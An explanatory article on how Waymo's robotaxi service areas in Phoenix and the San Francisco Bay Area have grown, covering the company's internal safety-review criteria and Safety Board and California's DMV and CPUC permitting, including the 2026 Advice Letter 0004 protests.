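# Robotaxi service areas in Phoenix and San Francisco: how they grow, who permits it, and whether the public accepts it

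## What is a robotaxi service area, and how far has it spread in Phoenix and San Francisco?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. The largest American operator, Waymo, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo sells rides only within set service areas. It picks part of a metropolitan area, tests its cars there, opens the area to riders, and enlarges it later. Its two oldest markets are Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. By autumn 2026, it covered more than 350 square miles in and around Phoenix and more than 330 in the Bay Area, each at least seven times the size of the city of San Francisco.

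A robotaxi trip is much like one with Uber or Lyft. The rider requests a car in an app and pays a base fee plus an amount for time and distance, according to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024). An electric car arrives with an empty driver's seat and ambient music playing. Waymo's *Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger* (2024) explains that the music is there partly because road noise bothers people more without the hum of an engine. Screens show stop signs and the shapes of nearby objects as the car's lidar, a laser scanner, detects them. The rider can share the trip with family so they know where she is. She notices the limits of the service only when she wants to go somewhere outside its map.

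The operational design domain is one of several things that set those limits. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the driving system and in which, in California, regulators permit it to drive. Freeways cross the Phoenix service area, but Waymo began taking members of the public onto them only in November 2025 (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). A year later it stopped freeway trips in both markets, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its cars from the state's freeways.

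A robotaxi service area is where a rider can order a trip. It is usually much smaller than the approved territory, where regulators allow an operator to run driverless cars. In November 2025, California's DMV published a map that added Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, Solano and Sonoma counties to Waymo's approved territory. The state's Public Utilities Commission cleared the company to charge for driverless rides there in August 2026. Even so, Bay Area residents could not take a robotaxi to the Napa Valley wineries because Waymo had not yet built the depots and digital systems to serve them, according to Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area*.

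Operators measure their experience in rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human behind the wheel, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Before a car drives that way, a trained employee called an autonomous specialist sits behind the wheel during testing and can take over. Once the car drives without a specialist, remote assistance staff give it guidance when its software cannot determine how to proceed, but they do not drive it. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) described the Phoenix rides as having no human driver in control, either in the vehicle or remotely. Remote assistance needs a data connection, and Scott Moura, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, told Mass Transit that a car without one could stall with no way to get it unstuck. A new county therefore needs good data coverage before its residents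 can ride.

### Phoenix: from the Chandler suburbs to 350 square miles

Waymo began carrying passengers in 2017 through an early rider program that used hybrid Chrysler minivans in the East Valley, the suburbs southeast of Phoenix around Chandler. It launched a ride-hailing service there, Waymo One, in late 2018. An employee rode along to monitor the car. By 2020, 5 to 10 percent of rides had nobody at the wheel, and only early riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements could take them.

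On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to its ordinary customers, who could now bring friends and talk about the rides (Waymo, 2020). The fleet had more than 300 minivans, and the driverless area was roughly 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. That was about half of the 100 square miles where Waymo had run self-driving operations since 2017, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo opens driverless autonomous vehicles to Phoenix public*. Waymo planned to bring back rides with a trained operator later that year, partly to serve places outside the driverless area.

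Waymo next opened a separate area in downtown Phoenix, where driverless rides started in August 2022, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Waymo adds 45 square miles of driverless ride-hailing service to Phoenix metro*. That December, it more than doubled the downtown area and connected it to Sky Harbor, the city's main airport (Waymo, 2022). Passengers took the airport's Sky Train to a station at 44th Street to meet their car.

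In May 2023, Waymo joined its downtown Phoenix and East Valley service areas (Waymo, 2023). The combined area covered nearly all of Tempe and extended into Scottsdale for the first time. It measured 180 square miles, close to four times the area of the 2020 launch. Waymo later added another 45 square miles, reaching Camelback Mountain and the South Mountain area.

In June 2024 Waymo added 90 square miles to its Phoenix service area, for a total of 315. The new parts included north Phoenix as far as Desert Ridge, more of Scottsdale's resorts and more of downtown Mesa. They also included land of the Salt River Pima–Maricopa Indian Community, the first tribal land where Waymo's cars had operated. By then, riders could use the airport's terminal curb between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and its train stations at any hour.

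For the next two years, the Phoenix service area seems hardly to have grown. In August 2026 Waymo added 55 square miles, mostly in Gilbert and Chandler, and In Business Magazine's *Waymo Expands into East Valley with 55-Square-Mile Addition* gave the new total as more than 350. Adding 55 to the 2024 total of 315 makes 370, so any other expansion in between was probably small. The new area is near the Mesa plant where Waymo installs its driving system in new cars. New cars for the Phoenix fleet can now drive themselves out of the plant and pick up a first passenger within minutes.

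Waymo's service area still excludes much of residential Mesa. Ian Linssen, the city's chief of emerging technology, told Axios in *Where Mesa officials want Waymos to go next* (2026) that Mesa had repeatedly asked Waymo to expand west. Waymo planned to add Mesa Gateway Airport next, which would be the third airport in the service area after Sky Harbor and Scottsdale Airpark.

### San Francisco: from a waiting list to San José

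San Francisco got its service later than Phoenix and in smaller steps. In August 2021, Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public, whom it called trusted testers, with an autonomous specialist in every car (Mexico Business News, *Waymo Drops Waitlist for Robotaxis in San Francisco*, 2024). It began driverless rides for its own staff in March 2022 (news story reproduced in Human Progress, *Waymo opens up its robotaxis to everyone in San Francisco*).

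In late 2022, Waymo gave its first driverless rides in San Francisco to passengers from outside the company. Waymo said its cars could by then drive the whole city at any hour without a safety driver, but the public could ride in only part of that area. Employees and their guests tried out the rest. Others joined a waiting list, which soon held tens of thousands of names. In May 2023, Waymo opened Fisherman's Wharf and North Beach to its testers while it waited for the last permit it needed to charge for rides.

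Paid rides in San Francisco began in August 2023, and Waymo dropped its waiting list there on June 25, 2024. Nearly 300,000 people had joined the list since it opened. Waymo (2024) compared that number to more than a quarter of the city's population, although the list included commuters and visitors. Waymo had opened its Phoenix service to everyone nearly four years earlier.

In August 2024 Waymo extended its San Francisco service area beyond the city for the first time, adding Daly City, Broadmoor and Colma, just to the south. That brought the total to 55 square miles, according to Waymo's *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders*. In March 2025 the company opened another 27 square miles in Silicon Valley, around its headquarters in Mountain View. It had tested cars there for years before offering public rides, according to Engadget's *Waymo expands to more cities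 in the Bay Area*.

Waymo now had two separate service areas in the Bay Area, as it had in Phoenix three years before, and it spent the rest of the year filling the gap between them. In June 2025 it added Brisbane, South San Francisco, San Bruno, Millbrae and Burlingame, and more of Palo Alto and Menlo Park. Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* gave a total of 250 square miles for California after that expansion, with more than 120 in Los Angeles, which leaves at most about 130 for the Bay Area.

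The largest single expansion came in November 2025, when Waymo opened service across the entire Peninsula down to San José, including the curb at San José's airport, and let some riders onto the freeways. The Bay Area service area grew to more than 260 square miles, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, or about twice its size in June.

In May 2026 Waymo added about 60 square miles, covering the San José neighborhoods of Willow Glen and Vista Park and the neighboring cities of Campbell and Cupertino. The Miami Herald's *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay* (2026) put the new total at more than 330 square miles. The company gave no date for Alameda and Contra Costa counties, across the bay.

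The latest extension came on October 27, 2026, when Waymo announced more territory in the southern Bay Area, with a connection to Berryessa station in San José. Berryessa is the southern end of BART, the regional rail system, which runs up the east side of the bay. A rider can now reach Oakland by robotaxi and train, though not by robotaxi alone. Waymo did not publish a separate figure for the Bay Area this time. It reported nearly 250 square miles added within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area combined, which was the size of its whole California territory sixteen months earlier.

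### Miles, rides, cities and rivals

Square miles measure how large an area riders can travel in, but they are a poor guide to how much the cars drive. Waymo publishes the distance driven, in rider-only miles, on its safety hub, a web page it updates as new crash reports come in.

| Metropolitan area | Rider-only miles through June 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 34% |
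| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 25% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 3% |
| Total | 271.3 million | 100% |

Two years earlier, in June 2024, the total was a little over 20 million. Growth has been especially steep in San Francisco, where Waymo had driven about 3.8 million rider-only miles by the end of March 2024. The five figures on Waymo's page add up to the whole 271.3 million, so that total evidently excludes miles in newer markets such as Miami and Houston, and the true total is higher.

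Weekly trips rose about as fast. Waymo reported more than 10,000 a week in May 2023 and more than 50,000 in June 2024. In June 2025 a company spokesperson told Axios that the average was 250,000 across San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. Waymo has since added most of the cities it now serves, so the number for late 2026 is presumably well above that.

The number of cities Waymo serves depends on who is counting and when. In May 2026, Waymo reported 11 cities and more than 1,400 square miles. On September 2, Compton (2026) counted 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, after the company began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Both counts are lower than the number of municipalities served, because Waymo treats the whole Bay Area as one city. They are also higher than the number of cities where anyone can order a car. In September,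 Waymo was admitting people in the three new cities gradually from a sign-up list, and it did not open San Diego and Tampa to everyone until October 14.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, competed with Waymo in San Francisco until regulators suspended its driverless cars in 2023, and it has since closed. Waymo's current competitors include Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla, whose Houston service area covered about 250 square miles in late October 2026. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), that is roughly the area Waymo was adding in a single week.

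### Why compare these two places

Phoenix has mostly wide, straight suburban streets and a dry climate, and Arizona has few requirements for companies that want to run driverless cars. San Francisco is dense, hilly and often foggy, and California requires permits from two agencies. Waymo estimates that on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways, human drivers have 1.95 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It based these estimates on police records, corrected for unreported crashes and weighted toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, San Francisco's streets are much harder to drive.

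San Francisco has both harder streets and stricter rules than Phoenix, so either could explain a delay there. The rules were fairly clearly the cause in May 2023, when Waymo was already carrying members of the public without a driver across most of the city, day and night, but lacked permission to charge them. The cause of earlier delays is less clear, because Waymo had also chosen to start in Phoenix and began carrying passengers there about four years earlier. Despite California's stricter rules, the Bay Area service area grew from 55 square miles to more than 330 between the summers of 2024 and 2026, while the Phoenix area grew from 315 to a little over 350.

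## How does an operator choose a new area and decide that it is ready?

Waymo appears to choose a new area largely on business grounds. It needs enough people who will pay for rides, and somewhere nearby to charge, clean and repair the cars. It then decides whether the cars can drive there safely through an internal review, which it has described in several papers since 2020.

### Choosing the place

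Waymo rarely explains why it picks one place over another. When it announced its October 2026 expansion, it named places riders could now reach, such as Torrance and the Nashville zoo, but gave no reasons for choosing them. Its other announcements give a better idea of how it chooses.

Demand is the easiest factor to see. Before Waymo opens a city to everyone, people sign up on an interest list, which shows the company roughly how many want rides. Between February and August 2026, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. Airports and stadiums also bring many trips to one place. Waymo's service area in Las Vegas is only 24 square miles, but the company began serving the main airport in October 2026, before opening the service to everyone, and has arranged a pickup area at the city's football stadium.

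A larger area needs more cars, or riders wait longer. In June 2026 Waymo had more than 3,000 cars according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026), and close to 4,000 according to Electrek's *Waymo buys Apple's abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M* (2026). It then served 1,400 square miles, so it had between two and three cars per square mile. At that density, the 55 square miles that Waymo added in Gilbert and Chandler in August would need about 120 to 160 cars. Waymo can also spread its existing cars more thinly, and it may well do so in quieter suburbs.

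Each car has to return to a depot to charge, and it earns no fares on the way. That favors areas next to the ones Waymo already serves, and the lack of a depot is part of why Waymo does not yet serve Napa. Mobile data coverage matters more for keeping the service running than for driving, because the main risk without it is that a car stalls. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo's cars do not need a constant connection to drive safely and never depend on remote staff for anything urgent.

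Waymo can probably add cars most easily in Phoenix, because new ones can drive straight into service from the Mesa plant it runs with the car-parts maker Magna. Cars for other cities have to travel to a local depot first, and can carry riders within hours of arriving, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Waymo expects the plant to build tens of thousands of cars a year at full capacity. In June 2026 it also bought a 5,500-acre proving ground in Wittmann, northwest of Phoenix, for $220 million.

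The plant has not obviously made the Phoenix service area grow faster. Waymo added far more territory in the Bay Area over the two years to summer 2026, so the supply of cars can't be the main factor in where it expands. One plausible reason for Phoenix's smaller expansion is that by 2024 its service area already covered most of the places where many people would pay for a ride.

Uber's app stopped offering Waymo rides in Phoenix in May 2026. Since 2023, riders there had been able to book a Waymo through either company's app, an option no other city had (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). The companies confirmed the change on June 29, after riders noticed that the cars had disappeared from Uber's app. Uber said the contract had reached its end date (Quartz, 2026). The program used just over a dozen cars, so ending it hardly affected how much of Phoenix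 Waymo could serve. Waymo returned the cars to its own fleet, which also makes deliveries for DoorDash and carries public transit passengers under a deal with Via. Those trips use cars that ordinary riders could otherwise take.

### The launch stages

Waymo brings a new city into service in stages, and each stage exposes problems that earlier ones could not. People first drive the cars by hand to map the streets, recording lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The map can't be used to predict how the software will behave there, so Waymo next switches the system on with an autonomous specialist behind the wheel. These drives expose the car to conditions that maps don't contain, such as the way local drivers merge or the corners where delivery vans double-park.

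Engineers then compare the system's driving in the new area with a baseline it has already met. If it does worse at one kind of junction than elsewhere, they have found a local quirk and adjust the software. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company finds fewer such quirks with each new city.

When the specialist takes the wheel to keep a road test safe, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed without her. Engineers therefore simulate the next few seconds as though she had done nothing. They also run new software against recordings of old drives, which lets them cover far more miles than real cars could. In 2020 Waymo was already simulating millions of miles a day. The weakness of these simulations is that engineers have to guess how another driver would have reacted to decide whether the simulated car would have hit theirs. Webb and colleagues acknowledged a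 fair degree of uncertainty about those reactions.

A simulated car may also brake better than a real one, so engineers brake a real car hard on a closed course and compare the result with the simulation. They can stage scenes there that would be too dangerous on a public road. The Wittmann site has a 115-acre imitation city, a freeway course, a four-mile oval and 35 acres for testing how cars handle. Electrek reported that Waymo would also use it for driverless testing and staff training. Waymo has other test sites in California and Ohio. Simulation and closed-course testing continue alongside road driving.

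Next, the operator removes the specialist, who until then could take over if a computer or sensor failed. A car that cannot continue its trip now has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable state, usually a stop. Remote staff and roadside crews have to deal with whatever follows. Waymo examines this step in more detail than any other and starts with a small area and few trips.

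An operator can't learn from empty cars whether people will find the pickup point, shut the doors or fasten their seat belts, so employees ride next. When Waymo prepared to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa in July 2026, it said only employees would ride at first. But employees know the product and may be forgiving. Invited riders bring luggage and children, and want to go to places testers didn't think of. Once the service opens to everyone, its riders also include tourists who have never read about it.

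Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone six months after it took its first invited riders. In Phoenix, its first market, it took about three years to go from its first public passengers to driverless rides open to everyone.

Waymo varies the order of these steps. When it started in downtown Phoenix in 2022, employees rode with specialists still at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). It also returns to earlier steps when it changes the car or the type of road. Employees took driverless trips for months in the Ojai, a new vehicle built by Zeekr, before Waymo offered free rides in it to selected members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). In Dallas, Waymo planned driverless freeway testing as the last step before taking passengers on freeways.

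### What Waymo means by safe

Waymo uses the car industry's definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Under the international standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Some risk always remains after engineers have done what they can, and the reviewers have to decide whether this residual risk is low enough.

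*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts hazards, or possible sources of harm, into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit. Behavioral hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as driving too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet in the real world, such as a stranger getting into the car with bad intentions.

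A single danger may need work in more than one layer. If dirt can block a sensor, engineers can install a cleaning system, program the car to slow down when a sensor is blocked, and have depot staff check the sensors every day.

For behavioral hazards, the 2023 paper also describes each test along five dimensions: how severe the harm could be; whether the robotaxi started the conflict or responded to somebody else's mistake; whether the test concerns obeying the law, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a crash that is about to happen; whether the robotaxi is operating normally or with a fault; and whether the test looks at single events or overall rates. This helps find situations that no test covers. For example, an excellent overall crash rate could hide poor performance when a sensor fails just as another driver runs a red light.

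Waymo sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses the safety case to explain and challenge its methods for approving launches, not to approve the launches themselves.

### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria that Waymo applies before a deployment. Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new vehicles and brand-new areas. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no autonomous vehicle company had shared so much detail before.

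| Criterion | What the reviewers want to know | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Have engineers listed the ways the system could cause harm, including breakdowns, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced the risks that exceed the target? | All three |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily could an attacker get in, and how much harm could follow? | Architectural |
| 3. Verification and validation | Does the system pass a measurable test for each written requirement, and how risky are the gaps? | All three |
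| 4. Collision avoidance testing | When someone else causes a dangerous situation, how does the car do compared with a model of good human driving? | Behavioral |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | How many crashes per million miles should Waymo expect, at each level of severity, compared with human drivers? | Behavioral |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often, and for how long, will cars stop improperly, delay traffic or need collecting? | Behavioral |
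| 7. Rules of the road | How reliably does the car obey traffic law? | Behavioral |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | How does the car behave close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? | Behavioral |
| 9. High-severity assessment | How does the car handle situations that could injure people badly, and how often do engineers still discover new ones? | Behavioral |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Have engineers dealt with the bugs that staff reported, judging each by its worst plausible outcome? | Architectural, behavioral |
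| 11. Risk management | Which risks remain above "very low", and has someone reviewed each one and kept to the deadline for resolving it? | All three |
| 12. Field safety | Can staff spot new dangers after launch, and suspend the service if they have to? | All three |

Criteria 4 and 5 compare the car with different human drivers. For collision avoidance, Waymo uses a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. For predicted crashes, it uses a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A car could beat this benchmark by never being drunk, so the comparison with an alert driver is more demanding in an emergency.

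Four of the criteria (system safety, verification, risk management and field safety) depend on whether staff have done certain work rigorously, as well as on how the car drives. Waymo also separately reviews its operations and its ability to handle incidents, for example when it adds freeways to a service that has used only surface streets.

### Who signs off

A specialist oversees each method behind the criteria, recommends a target for it and writes a report on each new release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams, so some of the people judging a launch also ran the product.

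Before each round of evaluation, the Board also approves the targets and can change those the committee proposes. This makes it harder to loosen a target after seeing a bad result.

Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe no separate procedure for settling disputes. Someone who disagrees has to make the argument through the method owner's report and presentation, before the Board makes the final decision. Board members can question the technical experts directly. If a risk stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, someone has to review and approve it individually. No criterion automatically outranks another, and a single failing score seldom decides the outcome, but Waymo has blocked whole deployments and restricted services already running because of a single event.

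After launch, anyone at Waymo can report a safety concern, and engineers on call day and night can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

The Board can also approve a release with conditions. It decides which roads and weather the release covers, how quickly the software reaches the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive, and how to divide those miles among cities.

### Working through a case: hills and fog

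Suppose Waymo wanted to extend a service that works well on flat, dry streets into a hilly district with frequent fog. The system safety review would change, though the cybersecurity review would hardly need to. Fog scatters light, which shortens the range of cameras and lidar, and the crest of a hill hides what is beyond it. Engineers would add these hazards to their list, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and write new requirements, such as a lower speed when the car can't see far ahead. The car would need to pass a test for each requirement.

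Collision avoidance testing would need new scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out just past the crest of a hill. Comparing the car with a model of an alert human driver is harder in fog, because a human can't see far in it either. If engineers let the model driver see through the fog, the car may be unable to match it, but if they give it normal human eyesight, the car might pass with a poor result.

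Human drivers have far more injury crashes in San Francisco than in Phoenix (6.71 per million miles against 1.95). A robotaxi with three per million miles would have a higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix but less than half the rate of those in San Francisco. If Waymo compares its cars only with local drivers, it can accept more injuries per mile in a district where human drivers crash more and still meet its crash benchmark. That makes sense if robotaxi trips replace trips that people would have driven themselves, but less sense if they are extra trips.

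Impeded progress might be the most difficult criterion to meet, since fog can cover a whole district at once. If the fog became thicker than the operational design domain allows, dozens of cars might stop within minutes, some of them on streets too narrow for anyone to pass. Reviewers would want to know how long the cars would stay there and how much traffic they would delay. They would also check whether specialists were still finding new kinds of dangerous situations on the hills, which would be a reason to wait however low the predicted crash rate was.

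The Board might then approve driving on the hills but not in fog. Favarò and colleagues mention denser fog as a condition that Waymo can exclude while it builds confidence. Cars would serve the district on clear days and stop accepting trips there when visibility dropped.

The Board could also cap the miles driven in the new district. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers expect one injury crash per million miles there but can't rule out four. Waymo would then expect two to eight injury crashes over two million miles, and 0.1 to 0.4 under a cap of 100,000 miles. The cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong, although so few miles would also teach Waymo little about rare crashes.

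### The dispute over self-assessment

Waymo's case for this method is that no single number can show that a car is safe. A fleet with a low crash rate may still block fire engines, and a car that obeys every traffic law may still fail to avoid a child who runs into the road. The 2025 paper also argues that engineers cannot yet combine such different risks into one total, so reviewers have to use judgment to weigh them. This is a good argument for collecting many kinds of evidence, but it doesn't settle who should weigh the risks.

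Waymo sets its own thresholds, keeps most of them private and decides whether it has met them. The 2025 paper contains no target values, and its criterion on high-severity situations has the letter X where a percentage would go. This secrecy matters more because the decision relies on judgment. If Waymo published a single crash limit, outsiders could check whether a launch had broken it. But with twelve criteria and no fixed weights, even someone who saw every result couldn't be sure what the Board should have decided.

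The 2023 paper also acknowledges a concern, which it traces to MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that people who write safety cases tend to collect evidence in their favor. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, an industry standard for safety cases, has long pressed companies to follow such standards and to have independent assessors check that they do. He also argues that beating the average human driver is not enough if the cars drive carelessly in some situations or shift risk onto pedestrians. Waymo's criteria on traffic law and vulnerable road users partly address his points about careless driving and pedestrians, but not his call for independent checking.

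To limit bias, Waymo had different people write and review its safety case. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods wrote it. The owners of the methods then checked it for accuracy, and a reviewer independent of both groups looked for bias. This is better than having engineers review their own work, but all of these people are internal to Waymo.

Waymo has given two reasons for not publishing the missing numbers. In 2020 it called its specific test scenarios and metrics proprietary. In 2025 Favarò and colleagues wrote that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures to use. They also pointed to other Waymo papers that explain how it sets some of its targets. The commercial reason is easy to understand. The second is weaker, because Waymo could publish provisional targets now and change them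 later, which might speed up the agreement it wants. One risk is that people would treat a provisional number as proof of safety, a mistake Waymo is trying to avoid.

Regulators have not filled the gap. In 2021 Waymo proposed that the US government let companies certify their own safety cases as a first step. International rules are more specific about method. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, but are somewhat weak in how they define acceptable risk. Of the two, only the EU rules tie their criteria to the system's operational design domain. In California, Waymo has to file an updated passenger safety plan when an expansion would materially affect the existing one.

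Outsiders can check more after a launch, because Waymo publishes crash data for its largest markets and its method of analysis. A good record is evidence that its thresholds have been strict enough so far. But it comes too late for the first riders in a new district, and it doesn't show how close any launch came to failing the review. An independent assessor could read the targets in confidence before a launch, which would provide much of what Koopman wants without publishing anything Waymo considers proprietary.

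## Who has to agree before the service area grows?

Once Waymo's Safety Board decides that a new part of Phoenix is ready, the company needs almost no outside approval to expand there. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve driving in the new area without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must approve carrying paying passengers. Federal regulators do not approve service areas in either state, but their vehicle rules apply in both.

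### California's two agencies

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with an autonomous specialist, testing without one, and deployment, which means putting the cars into public use. A company applying for deployment must state its operational design domain. The DMV checks that the company has supplied the required information and certifications. It must also be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo defines safety in nearly the same words, but in California a state official also has to judge what is unreasonable. To enlarge its area, a company must amend its application and wait for the DMV to approve it.

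Apart from geography, the DMV has put few limits on Waymo's domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists every kind of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo sets narrower limits for itself and can change them from day to day. If the Safety Board kept the cars out of foggy hills, for example, Waymo could later lift that limit without asking the DMV. With the freeway order of November 2026, however, the DMV itself removed a type of road from that domain.

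The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, the category that includes limousines and other hired cars. It has four permits for robotaxi companies.

| CPUC permit | At the wheel | Fares allowed | Main requirements | Held by Waymo or Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Specialist | No | DMV testing permit | Both |
| Driverless Pilot | Nobody | No | DMV driverless testing permit, passenger safety plan | Both |
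| Drivered Deployment | Specialist | Yes | DMV deployment permit | Waymo |
| Driverless Deployment | Nobody | Yes | DMV deployment permit, passenger safety plan | Waymo |

New entrants also have to attest to 30 days of driving on California roads. Waymo received its four permits between July 2019 and August 2023. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists Cruise, with its permits marked as suspended, but does not list Tesla.

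The passenger safety plan has to explain how a company will protect riders without a driver there to help. It covers finding the right car, getting out safely, dealing with hostile people, reaching staff during a trip and making a complaint. It also has to work for riders with disabilities. Waymo's plan describes a roof display with the rider's initials, an alert if someone opens a door as a cyclist approaches, and support staff who typically answer calls within 60 seconds. The plan does not have to show how well the car drives, because the CPUC leaves that to the DMV.

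A company applies to the CPUC by advice letter, a procedure the commission borrowed from utility regulation. For a first Driverless Deployment permit, staff prepare a recommendation and the commissioners vote. After that, the company has to send a new letter only when a change would materially affect its passenger safety plan. Staff can approve the change without a vote, but they may decide only whether it fits within what the commissioners have already authorized.

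Anyone can protest within 20 days, but only on limited grounds. A protester can argue that the company failed to give proper notice, that its letter contains a material error, or that approval would break a law or an earlier commission order. Disagreeing with a policy the commission has already adopted is not a valid ground. Objectors who lose can ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision, but the approval stays in effect during the review.

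In 2024, CPUC staff approved service in Los Angeles and on more of the San Francisco Peninsula. San Mateo County, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation, San Francisco's county transportation authority and a taxi workers' group objected and asked for a review, according to CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024). The commissioners upheld the approval that June.

| Waymo's letter | Main addition | Filed | Approved | Time at the CPUC |
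|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 34 weeks |
| 0002 | Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 6 weeks |
| 0003 | San José, more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 8 weeks |
| 0004 | Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, San Diego, the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 28 weeks |

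Staff approved the second and third letters within two months. The fourth took more than three times as long, although it was the same kind of letter.

### One expansion from start to finish

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, adding Oakland, Berkeley, Walnut Creek, Napa, Santa Rosa and other parts of the Bay Area, as well as Sacramento and San Diego. It also approved the new Ojai vehicle. Waymo still couldn't charge for driverless rides in the new territory.

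Waymo had filed its previous two letters with the CPUC within nine days of the DMV's approval, but it took almost ten weeks to file the next. Advice Letter 0004, dated January 28, 2026, came with a revised passenger safety plan. Riders could now adjust a pickup point from inside the car, sound the car's horn to find it, and request urgent help through a prompt on the screen. If a trip broke down, support staff could send a replacement car. The plan also described a team that rehearses responses to disruptions.

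By February 24, a week after the deadline, 29 letters of support had arrived from business groups, disability organizations, cyclists and others. Some supporters already worked with Waymo. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, for instance, had displayed a Waymo car at a vigil in Los Angeles. The letters show that Waymo had organized allies, but they are weak evidence of what most residents thought.

Two San Diego bodies protested. The Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, worried that stalled robotaxis would block streets and tracks, and pointed to the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say in whether the service came at all. MTS's taxi advisory committee warned of lost jobs and asked the CPUC to reject the letter.

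In its reply, Waymo (2026) pointed out that neither body had found fault with the safety plan itself. It also noted that San Francisco had once asked the commission to limit robotaxis to tests run jointly with local authorities. The commission had refused because that would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities a veto.

Staff later rejected both protests for similar reasons. They told MTS that driving safety was a matter for the DMV, and that taxi competition and local control belonged in the commission's general rulemaking. The CPUC therefore did not have to decide whether stalled cars would disrupt San Diego's trolleys. MTS could raise the issue with the DMV, but the DMV had approved the map two months before MTS had an advice letter to protest.

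In February staff extended their review of the letter to as late as June 27, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. On March 27 the Service Employees International Union filed a formal complaint alleging that Waymo was carrying unaccompanied minors, in breach of a commission decision and Waymo's own safety plan. CPUC (2026) set out the allegations in a ruling that May. Riders under 18 in California must travel with an adult account holder.

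On May 1, staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. The second question was close to MTS's complaint, though staff did not say whether the protest had prompted it. Waymo answered on May 15 in a supplement to its letter. For minors, it described age checks when people open an account, detection inside the car, and penalties for breaking its terms of service. For disruptions, it described its response teams, how it changes operations during an incident, and how it keeps riders informed. Staff opened a shorter protest period, which brought eight letters of support and no protests.

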